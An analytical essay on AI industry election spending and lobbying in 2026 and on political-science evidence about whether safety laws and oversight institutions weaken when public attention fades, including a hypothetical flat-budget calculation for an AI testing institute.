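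The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's AI law, the RAISE Act, and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him in the June Democratic primary. Bores warned that the spending would deter other politicians from regulating AI (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*).

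Figures for the other side vary. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, put the total for all the AI groups supporting Bores at $19 million, while Stan put the figure for Public First at about $15 million. Most of the difference is probably money from Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor who had pledged $3.5 million. Sledge's total for both networks, $21.3 million, is about $2 million lower than the total from Stan's figures, for no obvious reason.

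Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored his AI law and promised to pursue the same kind of rules in Congress. Lasher was already the favorite, and Rogelberg notes that Lasher had $10 million in support from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. So it is hard to tell whether the attack ads made a difference, and even if they did, Leading the Future ended up with another opponent who held similar views. The group did not celebrate, and a person familiar with its strategy said it was unlikely to run such a campaign against anyone else, according to a news report reposted by the advocacy group Encode AI.

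After the primaries, both networks largely avoided close races. They had put $50.7 million into primaries, but Sledge found in late October that only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become.

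It spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive general election, but its candidate still lost. It spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham, who was beaten by a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) put that spending at $4.1 million. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

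The losses do not show what voters think of AI regulation. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress, and Stan noted that most Republicans backed by either AI camp lost. In Alabama, Public First spent $960,000 supporting a candidate in a Republican primary who then lost the general election. But it also spent $600,000 against a Republican congressman in Colorado, who lost his seat to a Democrat.

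A high success rate means equally little, because a group can get one by supporting candidates who are going to win anyway. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, according to an article on Rep. Lieu's office website. White (2026) showed in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the main crypto super PAC's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favorites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

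### Why the totals differ

Reports of how much AI interests spent range from tens of millions of dollars to the "hundreds of millions" in Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026). Some counts include crypto companies. Others record money raised, as in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), or money for state elections, as in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

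| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | Crypto and AI super PACs together | White |
| More than $140 million | Money that Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised by April | Axios |
| $79 million | AI super PAC spending on House and Senate races | Stan |
| $65 million | Money Meta set aside for state elections | *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* |
| $50.7 million | The two largest AI networks' spending on primaries | Sledge |

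Crypto accounted for about $170 million of the $250 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI and agrees with the tracker. Crypto's larger share also explains why White could report that nearly three-quarters of the combined money went to competitive races while Sledge found AI groups avoiding them. Crypto groups spent $64 million on the Ohio Senate race alone.

The $79 million is the best figure for federal elections, but it understates total election spending. It comes from Citation Needed's *Elections* tracker, which counts super PAC spending for or against federal candidates and lists direct gifts to candidates separately. The tracker leaves out state races. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reported that those races have attracted money from both sides. The omission is significant because states have passed most of the AI laws that Leading the Future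 wants Congress to override.

### What the midterms mean for Olson's prediction

Olson's theory of who organizes fits this case well. In July, Leading the Future had about $31 million in the bank, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Guardrails Alliance, a new group of tech workers and activists who want strong AI rules, had nearly $400,000. Most of the money on the pro-regulation side came from Anthropic and wealthy people close to the industry. So the public had help from a second concentrated interest rather than overcoming the problem Olson described.

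That help was substantial. Rogelberg reported that by late June, groups favoring stronger rules had spent nearly $28 million on federal races, compared with $22 million for their opponents. But the public has no control over that help. Anthropic may sincerely want strong rules, may expect to gain from them, or both, and its position could change with its business or its leadership. Companies that disagree about testing could also unite against a rule that hurts all of them, such as a strict liability law. In the invented example, a divided industry means that one of the five companies favors the rule, which puts the public in a much better position for as long as that company continues to favor it.

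The election defeats are weaker evidence against the worry than they look, because the public pays the most attention during elections, and the companies' advantage should be greatest when few people are watching. Leading the Future seems to have understood this. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI and crypto industries' ads in the Illinois primaries seldom mentioned the industries themselves, which suggests they doubted that voters agreed with them.

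Winning seats may not have been the main aim either. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the spending was partly a signal to other politicians that they would become targets if they led a push for AI regulation without the industry's input. Some politicians clearly weren't frightened. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, attacked AI money during his campaign and won his June race for the state Senate, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). But politicians who decided not to introduce a bill are much harder to find. One could check whether legislators who sponsored AI bills before the Bores campaign sponsored fewer afterward, compared with their bills on other subjects.

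### Lobbying continues between elections

Lobbying gets much less publicity than elections, and AI companies are doing more of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). That was also 23% more than in the previous quarter, which implies about $6.1 million for April to June, but Issue One's figures for the same companies total only $4.4 million for those months. The two groups may treat payments to outside lobbying firms differently. Issue One also reports that Anthropic's spending is rising and reached a company record of $1.97 million for April to June.

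Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million from July to September. Issue One counted $41.8 million from January to June across 11 large technology companies and their trade associations, 10% more than a year earlier. By the broadest measure, in Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026), Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025.

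At the third-quarter rate, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spend about $30 million a year, much less than a single rule could cost one of them. They could keep spending at this rate for decades, whereas the $79 million election campaign depended on a few donors who may not want to repeat it.

Large technology companies declared €73 million in lobbying spending in Brussels in 2026, nearly 60% more than in 2020 and more than any other sector, according to Pisonero Hernández (2026). The figure comes from LobbyControl's *Lobby League 2026* (2026), which covers only companies and associations that declare at least €1 million a year. A broader count put lobbying spending by the whole digital industry at €151 million in 2025, up from €113 million in 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025).

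American companies also get a lot of access. Google had 302 meetings with EU officials and legislators after the 2024 European election, Apple had 257 and Amazon had 239, according to a Financial Times count summarized in *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (Andersen, 2026). *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (Kitson, 2026) notes that no single European company had as many. The totals cover all of these companies' lobbying, including on app stores and advertising, so they are a poor measure of pressure on AI rules. But they do suggest that when the EU revises those rules, the largest companies will already have people in Brussels who know the officials.

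## Do governments act differently when few people are watching?

Politicians behave somewhat differently when the news is about something else. When their donors and constituents want different things, US House members side with the donors more often in the days after a disaster or mass shooting. Presidents tend to sign controversial orders just before big news days. Companies also seem to break more rules after a local newspaper closes, and fewer after a regulator publicizes a nearby company's violations. But researchers have measured most of these effects over days, or three years at most. It is much less clear whether an expert agency weakens over decades because hardly anyone follows its work.

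### Quiet politics

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper explained why public attention matters. He studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes. Few voters followed the subject, and the rules mostly matched what the managers of large companies wanted, whichever party was in power.

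Culpepper explained this by what politicians stand to gain. When voters don't care about a technical subject, a politician has little reason to master it and tends to defer to the managers who understand it. Those managers also sit on the committees that draft the rules, and reporters rely on them for explanations. Once many voters care, politicians can win support by taking on business, and managers' expertise and access give them less influence. Culpepper's example of an issue many voters cared about was executive pay, where managers had a harder time getting their way.

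By this standard the 2026 midterms were a noisy contest, and AI industry money did badly in them. Culpepper's theory suggests that such money would have more influence in a working group that decides what an AI auditor has to check.

Case studies like his can't easily isolate the effect of attention, though. An issue usually draws public attention because of a scandal or a rising cost, which might have changed policy even if the public had never heard about it. A cleaner test would use cases where attention fell for a reason unrelated to the issue.

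### Votes in Congress after a disaster

On December 5, 2007, a gunman killed eight people at a mall in Omaha, Nebraska. The next day the House voted on a major energy bill. The shooting had no connection with energy, but it took up news time that might have gone to the vote. Balles, Matter and Stutzer (2018), in *Special Interest Groups versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention*, used events like this as chance distractions from politics. They studied 490 votes on the final passage of bills between 2005 and 2014, and for each one they estimated what two groups wanted:

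- **Donors.** The nonprofit MapLight records which organizations publicly supported or opposed a bill. The researchers added up what each representative had received from interest groups on each side during the previous two-year election cycle, and took the difference.
- **Constituents.** Nobody polls every district on every bill, so the researchers used people in the district who had donated to campaigns as a stand-in. They assumed that a donor who worked for an oil company, for example, shared the oil industry's position.

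The two sides conflicted in 15% of the roughly 204,000 individual decisions to vote yes or no.

The researchers counted a vote as distracted if it came within a few days of one of the period's deadliest disasters, terrorist attacks or US mass shootings. To check that these events crowded out other news, they measured the length of the top three stories on the evening broadcasts. They excluded industrial and transport disasters abroad, which had no clear effect on coverage, leaving 62 distracted votes.

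They then compared how well money and constituents' views predicted votes on distracted and ordinary days, adjusting for each bill's overall popularity and each representative's general willingness to support bills from either party. The table shows the percentage-point change in the chance of a vote in a group's favor.

| Situation | $42,000 more from interested donors | Net support among constituents 3.5 points higher |
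|---|---|---|
| No conflict, ordinary news | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| No conflict, distracted news | About the same | About the same |
| Conflict, ordinary news | 5.6 | About zero |
| Conflict, distracted news | 10.9 | Not clearly different from zero |

Donors give to politicians who already agree with them, so the ordinary-day figure of 5.6 points doesn't prove that money changed any votes. The rise to 10.9 is harder to explain that way, because a shooting can't change who gave money the year before.

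Even on ordinary days, when constituents disagreed with the donors, the strength of constituents' views made almost no difference to how representatives voted. Normal news coverage was apparently too limited to help them, which fits Culpepper's view that most policy gets little public attention most of the time.

Consistent with attention being the cause, milder disasters did not produce the effect, and it disappeared within a day or two after the heavy coverage ended. The researchers also randomly labeled ordinary voting days as distracted 500 times, and 6% of these trials produced a larger effect than the real one, so luck is an unlikely but possible explanation. In the final version, published under the same title, Balles, Matter and Stutzer (2024) extended the analysis to 666 votes from 2005 to 2018 and again found that money predicted votes significantly better on distracted days.

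The 2018 version found no sign that party leaders caused this by scheduling awkward votes for days when the public was distracted. Votes after a disaster involved no more conflicted representatives than other votes, and bills did not reach a final vote any faster. The 2024 version also attributes the effect more to individual opportunism than to scheduling. Vin Weber, a former Republican congressman quoted in the 2018 version, openly described the reasoning, saying that if nobody else cares much, "the special interest will get its way".

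The effect on actual legislation is probably small. In a simpler calculation that ignored the amounts of money, conflicted representatives were about 14 or 15 percentage points less likely to vote with their constituents on ordinary days, and a distraction lowered that likelihood by another three to five points. If 15% of the House's 435 members are conflicted on a typical bill, a distraction changes about two or three votes. On the 2007 energy bill, which passed by 235 votes to 181 and had 165 conflicted members, it would have changed perhaps five to eight.

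The two sides also don't correspond neatly to industry and the public. Most of the conflicted members on the energy bill had received money from its supporters, who included alternative energy companies, farmers, environmental groups and unions. The constituents who opposed it tended to have ties to oil, gas and mining, so siding with the "special interest" in this case meant voting for clean energy. Someone who worries a little about AI but has never donated to a campaign would not appear in this kind of data. The study is therefore good evidence that attention affects whom politicians listen to, but weaker evidence that a diffuse public loses when attention falls.

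### Presidents choose their moment

Unlike a representative, who has to vote when the House votes, a president can choose when to sign an executive order. *Media Attention and Strategic Timing in Politics* (Djourelova and Durante, 2019) examines every order that US presidents signed between 1979 and 2016. It measures how much other news there was by the length of the top television news stories, excluding stories about the orders themselves.

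Presidents were more likely to sign an order the day before a heavy news day. When the top stories ran five minutes longer, the chance that the president had signed an order the day before was 2.3 percentage points higher, compared with an average of about 10%. The pattern appeared only when the president's opponents controlled Congress. It came mainly from orders on subjects the two sides had recently disagreed about, and was absent for routine orders.

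Presidents seem to have timed these orders deliberately. The orders coincided with news the White House could predict, such as campaign events and sports, but not with earthquakes or terrorist attacks. Djourelova and Durante think presidents aimed for the next day's news because that is when critics in Congress respond on television. In their VoxEU summary, they report no strategic timing for orders the White House had announced in advance.

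This evidence is about when presidents act, and a president who waits for a busy news day may sign the same order anyway. But it suggests that presidents expect coverage to hurt them politically. They may be right, because under divided government their approval ratings tended to fall when the news covered their orders. A president who wanted to weaken AI oversight by executive order would have the same reason to hesitate if the order was certain to make the news.

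### When local coverage disappears

Some places get little political news for years at a time. A newspaper tends to cover a representative more when most of its readers live in that representative's district. Some newspaper markets match a district closely, while district boundaries split others because of geography or gerrymandering. In *Press Coverage and Political Accountability*, Snyder and Strömberg (2010) used these differences to compare well-covered and poorly covered members of Congress.

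Voters in poorly covered areas were less likely to remember their representative's name and less able to describe or rate them. Their representatives also did less for their districts. For example, they testified at fewer congressional hearings, and their districts received less federal money. Districts usually keep their boundaries for about ten years, so this is better evidence about long periods of inattention than the study of disasters. However, the evidence is mostly about how hard politicians work to get things for their own district. Testing an AI model protects people everywhere, so a well-covered representative might put more effort into winning a local data center instead.

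Less coverage may also affect the companies that regulators oversee. In *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town* (2021), Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter examined 26,450 violations of federal rules at large US companies' workplaces between 2000 and 2017. In the three years after a local newspaper closed, violations at nearby workplaces rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%. Because the number of violations rose so little, most of the increase in penalties must have come from larger fines per violation.

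Newspapers often close because the local economy is in trouble, and a struggling factory might cut corners anyway. To address this, Heese and colleagues looked at closures linked to the spread of Craigslist, a website that took much of newspapers' classified advertising income. Violations rose after those closures too. The effect was also concentrated in counties with only one newspaper, where a closure left no local paper.

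These figures cover only violations that a federal agency caught. Recorded violations and fines rose after the local reporters were gone, when they should have fallen if regulators had relaxed. This is a mild sign that federal agencies keep enforcing their rules after local press coverage disappears, though some regulators may still have eased off if misconduct grew by more than the records show.

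### What a press release did for workplace safety

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts inspect less than 1% of American workplaces in a year. In 2009, OSHA began issuing a press release to local newspapers and trade magazines whenever the fines from an inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. It did not announce these cutoffs, so companies could not aim for a fine just below them. Where the cutoff was $40,000, a workplace fined $39,000 was probably much like one fined $41,000, except that the second was far more likely to appear in the local paper.

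In the working paper *Regulation by Shaming* (2017), the economist Matthew Johnson compared what inspectors later found at neighboring workplaces in the same industry. He estimated that one press release led to 73% fewer violations at workplaces within five kilometers. The improvement lasted for at least the three years he examined. Inspections prompted by a death or serious accident also became less common. The drop in violations was smaller over larger areas, at about 36% within 10 kilometers and 30% within 50, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020). Workplaces in other industries did not change.

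The published version, Johnson (2020), has a more famous number. OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. Johnson explained the calculation to a trade magazine, in Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*:

1. In the three years after a release, OSHA carried out about 311 inspections in the same industry within 50 kilometers.
2. Those inspections found about 30% fewer violations than they otherwise would have.
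3. An earlier study had found that a typical inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 48%.
4. Multiplying 311 by 30% and dividing by 48% gives about 194, so the published figure presumably comes from less rounded numbers.

The figure of 210 depends heavily on the area chosen. The 2017 draft counted only about 20 inspections within five kilometers and arrived at "at least 40". The calculation also assumes that an ordinary inspection has no effect on the neighbors. There is good evidence that publicity worked, but the figure is a rough illustration.

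Johnson also tried to find out why companies reacted. Where local unions were relatively strong, a press release led to 3.9 fewer violations per inspection, and where they were weak it had no detectable effect. Johnson concluded that employers wanted to avoid trouble with their workers, who could use bad publicity to demand safer conditions. The evidence fits less well with the idea that companies thought OSHA was cracking down on particular hazards, because they improved at least as much on other kinds of violation as on the kind the release described.

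Customers can also react. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, Starbucks dropped a flavoring supplier a week after OSHA publicized the supplier's violations. In the same source, Johnson said company lawyers had told a former head of OSHA that their clients feared a press release more than a fine.

So publicity could work without interesting the general public, as long as it reached people who could put pressure on the company. This is encouraging for AI oversight, because a critical audit might influence an AI company's engineers and business customers even if few voters heard of it. But those people would need some leverage, since the same kind of press release achieved nothing in the areas with weak unions.

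Some critics dispute the findings, and others object to the method. Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA before the policy began, told Safety+Health that too many things affect safety to credit a press release for improvements, and that he doubted the releases had a long-term effect. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticized the releases for using emotional language and for mentioning that an employer had exercised its constitutional right to ask for a search warrant. OSHA could also publish a release on the day it issued penalties, before the company had much chance to contest them.

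The Trump administration discontinued the policy in 2017, and OSHA's first releases that spring promoted workshops and partnerships with industry, according to the construction magazine ENR. Releases stopped again in January 2025, according to Humber's *When OSHA stops talking, workers pay the price*. By February 2026, OSHA's *News Releases* page was listing enforcement cases again. None of these changes required amending the safety law, which is an argument for writing publication duties into the law itself.

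### From a few days to several decades

A long quiet period could do more damage than a short distraction. A representative who votes the way a donor wants during a disaster knows that the news will return to politics within a week, and that an opponent may bring up the vote at the next election. An official who expects nobody to check their decisions for ten years has less to fear. Small concessions on budgets and inspections could also add up over those years.

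But a long period also gives other people time to notice that an agency has stopped doing its job. After a mass shooting, almost every newsroom turns to the same story, whereas over ten years, trade reporters, nonprofits, courts and rival companies can all discover the problem and try to alert the public. Victories for donors may not accumulate, because different donors win on different bills and a law that survives one vote remains in force until the next.

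Unlike legislators, agency staff don't run for office or raise campaign money, so the trade-off between donors and constituents affects them only indirectly, through the politicians who set their budgets and choose their leaders. As Wilson noted, professional training and fear of scandal also influence how agency staff behave, and both could keep them working properly when nobody is looking. A more direct test would compare the fines that one agency imposes for similar violations in heavy and light news weeks. If the fines were the same, that would suggest officials depend less on public attention than representatives do. Showing what happens over decades would still require much longer records.

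The large AI companies are in the news every day, so the loss of a local newspaper would hardly matter to them. But the details of AI oversight can still get little attention, partly because very few reporters can tell whether a test for dangerous abilities was too easy. If Culpepper is right, the companies are most likely to get their way on questions such as which models a law covers or what documents an auditor may see.

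## Are neglected safety laws repealed, or weakened while they stay on the books?

Legislatures seldom repeal laws that people have forgotten. In the best study of the question, nearly 80% of the American state policies that had narrowly won a public vote were still in force a century later. But a law can stay in force without anyone enforcing it. Its budget, staff and rules can fall short of what the work requires for decades without any legislator voting to weaken it.

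### Laws that barely passed and barely failed

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff (2023) studied whether passing a policy still makes a difference decades later. A popular policy would probably exist today even if it had lost its first vote, so he compared policies that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed. He traced more than 800 state policies that Americans had voted on since 1900, all with results within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, which was usually 50%. A measure that got 50.5% was hardly more popular than one that got 49.5%, and bad weather on election day might have reversed either result. If the two groups had very different histories afterward, the vote itself was probably the reason. Johnson's study of OSHA press releases relied on the same logic.

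Many of the measures that narrowly failed passed later, mostly in the first few decades. After 100 years, just under 80% of the measures that had narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*, passing raised the chance that a policy was in effect 20, 40 and 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points.

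The 80% matters more here than the gap between the groups. Almost half the voters had opposed these policies, yet only about one in five of the policies was gone a century later, and some of those had become obsolete. The effect was about as large for policies with a big impact on state budgets, so triviality doesn't explain why the policies lasted. Freitas-Groff found a similar pattern in acts of Congress and in foreign referendums, though with fewer cases and shorter histories.

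He thinks policies last mainly because people lose interest in them. A question tends to reach the ballot when unusually many people care about it, and their interest then drops back toward its normal level. After that, few politicians or campaigners find the question worth reopening, whichever side won. He found no sign that voters had come to like the policies more, or that the policies had built up their own support. On this account, the loss of attention that is supposed to endanger AI oversight helps keep old laws in place.

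When public attention fades, defeated measures usually stay defeated too. Their supporters do try again. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, found that towns where a vote on preserving land barely failed went on to hold about 0.5 more such referendums. But most of the narrowly defeated measures that Freitas-Groff studied were still not law after a century. A government that doesn't act while the public is alarmed may wait a long time for another chance.

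### How far this applies to AI

Persistence was weaker for policies that were likely to keep attracting interest, such as those that directly affected many people or had a lot of news coverage before the campaign. If AI stays in the news, public inattention may protect its laws less. Persistence also seemed weaker where the two sides could bargain over how strict a policy should be. Tax proposals and bills in Congress that failed at first often passed later in a milder form, so winning the first vote mattered less. Most AI rules allow this kind of bargaining, because legislators can change which models a law covers, how soon a company must report an incident and how large the fines are.

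The bigger difficulty is that, in Freitas-Groff's explanation, everyone loses interest in a policy, including the people who lost the vote, whereas the worry about AI is that the companies will stay interested. He pooled policies with many kinds of opponents, so his averages can't show how a law fares against a few firms that employ lobbyists. Campaign finance records identify the main donors for and against recent ballot measures, so someone could use them to check whether measures opposed by an industry lasted as long as the others.

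Repeal campaigns seem to need a well-known target. Mayhew and Yan examined three memorable American repeal drives, against Prohibition, the Affordable Care Act and a section of the Taft-Hartley Act that lets states ban contracts requiring workers to join a union. Only the drive against Prohibition succeeded. Three famous cases can't show how often repeal works. But after Congress failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act in 2017, it weakened the law by eliminating the tax penalty for going without insurance, one of the law's main means of enforcement.

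### Programs and executive orders are less secure

Government programs depend more on who is in power. In *After Enactment*, Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010) followed the domestic programs the US government set up between 1971 and 2003. Programs were more likely to end or shrink when the balance of parties in Congress had shifted since they began. This emphasis on changing coalitions is compatible with Freitas-Groff's emphasis on fading interest. Many programs need money from Congress every year, which gives opponents a regular chance to try to cut or end them, while a state law that bans something needs no such renewal.

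A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order with a signature, but Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, studied orders issued from 1937 to 2021 and found that about 75% had never been revoked. Orders that immediately moved or gave away government property or staff were about nine percentage points less likely to be revoked, presumably because revoking them would achieve less, just as revoking an order to release a document can't make it secret again after the public has read it.

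Presidential orders are at risk when the presidency changes party. Presidents have dropped or restored a ban on foreign aid to groups that provide abortions at every such change since the 1980s, and neither party has ever lost interest in the subject. Orders that have lasted a long time can still be revoked. Lowande and Poznansky gave the example of a Clinton order on environmental justice that had outlasted two presidents who opposed the work it supported, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. He also revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office.

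### How a law can survive while its protection shrinks

By the early 2000s, many political scientists thought the American welfare state had withstood its critics, because Congress had made few large cuts. In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, Hacker (2004) agreed that most programs had survived, but argued that they protected people less because they had not been updated as jobs and families changed. He called this drift, a change in a policy's effects without much change in its structure. For example, Congress left the federal minimum wage at $7.25 an hour after 2009, and by 2025 inflation had reduced its value by about a third.

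Drift suits opponents of a policy because they only have to stop other people from updating it. In Hacker's main example, a 1974 federal law on workplace benefits included a little-noticed clause that exempted health plans from state regulation if the employer paid for care directly. Companies rushed to set up such plans, which took more and more workers out of the states' reach. Employers then only needed to keep Congress from changing the clause, which they did fairly easily. A national AI law could have a similar effect if it included broad preemption, which displaces state laws on the same subject, and Congress then failed to fill the gaps.

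Hacker thought the form of weakening depends on how hard it is to change the law and how much freedom it gives the people who carry it out:

- If the law is hard to change and leaves little freedom, opponents can let it drift.
- If it is hard to change but leaves a lot of freedom, they can turn it to other purposes from the inside, which political scientists call conversion.
- If they can pass new laws but the old one has strong defenders, they can add a competing scheme beside it.
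- If nothing stands in their way, they can rewrite or repeal it openly.

Legislators must choose how much detail to write into an AI law. A law that specifies which tests a developer must run is hard to weaken through interpretation but will soon be out of date. A law that lets an agency choose the tests can keep up with the technology, but a hostile agency head could choose easy ones. Automatic updates can help, as when a benefit is linked to prices, but it is harder to find a reliable index of how dangerous AI models have become.

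Drift can also make a policy larger or stricter. In *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, Galvin and Hacker (2020) compared two policies that had shrunk through drift, labor law and health care, with two that had grown, welfare and disability insurance. Suppose an AI law covers every model trained with more than a fixed amount of computing. As computing gets cheaper, the law will reach smaller developers whom nobody had worried about. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing than that amount, the law will miss them. Both changes could happen under the same law without legislators choosing either.

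A rule's age therefore does not prove harmful drift. Waddan, Béland and Rocco (2015), in *Reassessing Policy Drift*, point out that inaction is hard to see, so showing its effects takes strong evidence. To make a convincing case, a researcher would have to show what the policy was meant to achieve and that it now achieves less. To blame opponents as well, the researcher would have to identify a realistic update that they blocked.

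### A safety law that stayed on the books

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the US Environmental Protection Agency power to restrict dangerous chemicals. The agency used it in 1989 to ban most products containing asbestos, but a court overturned most of the ban in 1991. The law stayed on the books, but the ruling set such a demanding standard of proof that the agency did not complete another ban on an existing chemical under that power before Congress rewrote the law in 2016.

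Galvin and Hacker argue that people harmed by drift often turn to the states or the courts, and that the resulting complications can persuade those who benefited from the drift to accept reform. Before the national chemical law was rewritten, several states had begun restricting chemicals themselves, and much of the chemical industry came to support an update, partly to avoid a patchwork of state rules. State AI laws might put similar pressure on AI companies, which would be one reason for the companies to want federal preemption of those laws without new national duties in return.

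### Six routes to weaker oversight

Galvin and Hacker mention regulators that ended up with too few inspectors as the population or the regulated activity grew. An oversight institution can also weaken in several other ways, most of which require no change to the main law.

| Route | What happens | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Funding stays flat while the work grows | Money per test or inspection, after inflation |
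| Vacant posts | Cases wait, or a board has too few members to vote | Vacancies and the backlog of cases |
| Raised thresholds | Companies that the law used to cover become exempt | The number of companies covered |
| Unwritten rules | An agency never finishes the detailed rules that a law requires | Missed deadlines |
| Delegated inspection | Companies check their own work and the overseer reviews the results | The share of checks the overseer does itself |
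| Unpublished reports | The overseer keeps working but stops releasing its findings | Gaps in a regular series |

Of these routes, only a flat budget is clearly drift in Hacker's sense. The others involve a decision or a failure to carry out a legal duty. Raising a threshold usually means changing a law or regulation, as when Congress exempted many large banks from stricter supervision in 2018. Delegation may need only an agency's permission if the law already allows it, as U.S. law does for parts of aircraft certification.

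Vacancies can stop an institution's work completely. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from US government employees, had too few members to decide cases from January 2017 to March 2022. More than 3,000 cases piled up, though the law that created the board was in force the whole time. Missing rules can also keep a law from working for a while. In 2008, after drivers had killed small children while reversing, Congress ordered car regulators to write a rule on rear visibility by 2011, but they didn't finish it until 2014.

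Some of these changes may be sensible. A higher threshold can spare companies that pose little danger, and a developer's own engineers may find a fault that a government inspector would miss. The changes are more worrying in combination, because an agency with too few staff has to rely more on the companies' own checks, and once it stops publishing reports, outsiders can't tell how much those checks miss.

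### What a flat budget does in ten years

A hypothetical AI testing institute has a budget of $20 million a year. In its first year, it carries out 100 evaluations at $200,000 each. The legislature neither cuts nor raises the budget in later years. Prices rise by 3% a year, and the number of evaluations needed rises by 30% a year because companies release more models and each can do more.

After one year, the real money available per evaluation is 1 ÷ (1.03 × 1.30), or about 75% of the original amount. The same fraction applies again every year:

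| Years later | Evaluations needed | Real money per evaluation | Share of the starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $200,000 | 100% |
| 1 | 130 | $149,000 | 75% |
| 3 | 220 | $83,000 | 42% |
| 5 | 371 | $46,000 | 23% |
| 10 | 1,379 | $10,800 | 5% |

If the institute kept spending the equivalent of $200,000 on each evaluation, in the tenth year it could afford only about 74 of the 1,379 it needed. It would have to choose between testing every model superficially and testing about one in twenty properly, and in either case a minister could truthfully say that the government had never cut the budget.

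Inflation causes little of the decline in funding per evaluation. Even if the legislature raised the budget in line with prices, the institute would have only about 7% of its original funding per evaluation after ten years. To keep up with the growing number of evaluations as well, the budget would have to grow by about 34% a year, reaching $370 million by then. Few legislatures would agree to that for a subject voters weren't following.

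The 30% figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that evaluations never get cheaper. If automation cut their real cost by about 23% a year, an inflation-linked budget would be enough. That is possible, since AI can do a growing share of the testing, but relying on a company's own model to test that company's products would create a new problem for the institute. Without such savings, the money per evaluation would halve in less than two and a half years, long before most people would consider the institute neglected.

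### When neglect protects and when it harms

If AI oversight is forgotten, the duties written into law will probably outlast the government's ability to check whether companies meet them. A law that requires companies to report serious incidents stays in force until a legislature or a court removes it, so neglect helps it survive. An institute that tests AI models is harmed by neglect because it needs new money and staff, and it must regularly replace its tests as the models change. Neglect also threatens a law with a sunset clause, which ends the law on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

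The same amount of neglect could do far more damage to AI oversight than to fire safety. A rule requiring smoke detectors in apartments can stay effective for twenty years with little attention because fires and apartments change slowly, but AI models change so quickly that an evaluation could be obsolete within a year.

A neglected law is fairly safe if the companies it regulates forget it along with everyone else. If they keep watching, they have a reason not to attack it openly, because a repeal campaign could remind the public why the law exists. Galvin and Hacker note that blocking an update is less visible than changing a law and harder to trace to anyone. A company that wanted relief from a law might therefore leave it alone and oppose a larger budget for its enforcement. Some old laws may have survived partly because their opponents found they didn't need to repeal them.

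## Do people defend a protection they no longer notice?

People rarely defend a protection they don't notice. They will fight to keep their health insurance, but they don't see the disasters that safety rules prevent. Some reforms that benefit the general public have lasted anyway, often because companies came to depend on them. Few companies depend on AI oversight so far, and those most likely to would each try to shape it to suit their own business.

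### Benefits people can see

Policy feedback is the effect an existing policy has on who organizes to defend or attack it. Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people over 65, is the standard example of a policy that created its own defenders. Congress passed it in 1965, and it was running within a year. President Johnson was so sure the elderly would protect it that he pushed a leader of the American Medical Association into promising, in front of reporters, that doctors would obey the new law. Patashnik and Zelizer (2013) recount this in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* and note that Medicare has had consistent support in Congress ever since.

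In 1993, the political scientist Paul Pierson set out two conditions for this kind of public response. People have to notice some result in their own lives and be able to trace it to the government.

The second condition often fails. Mettler and Koch (2012), in *Who Says They Have Ever Used A Government Social Program?*, analyzed a 2008 survey in which 57% of Americans said they had never used one. When interviewers then named 21 programs, only 4% of respondents turned out to have used none of them. According to the full list in Good Authority's *The invisible American welfare state* (2011), 60% of people who had deducted mortgage interest from their taxes had denied using a government social program, compared with 25% of those who had received food stamps. About 40% of Medicare users had also denied it.

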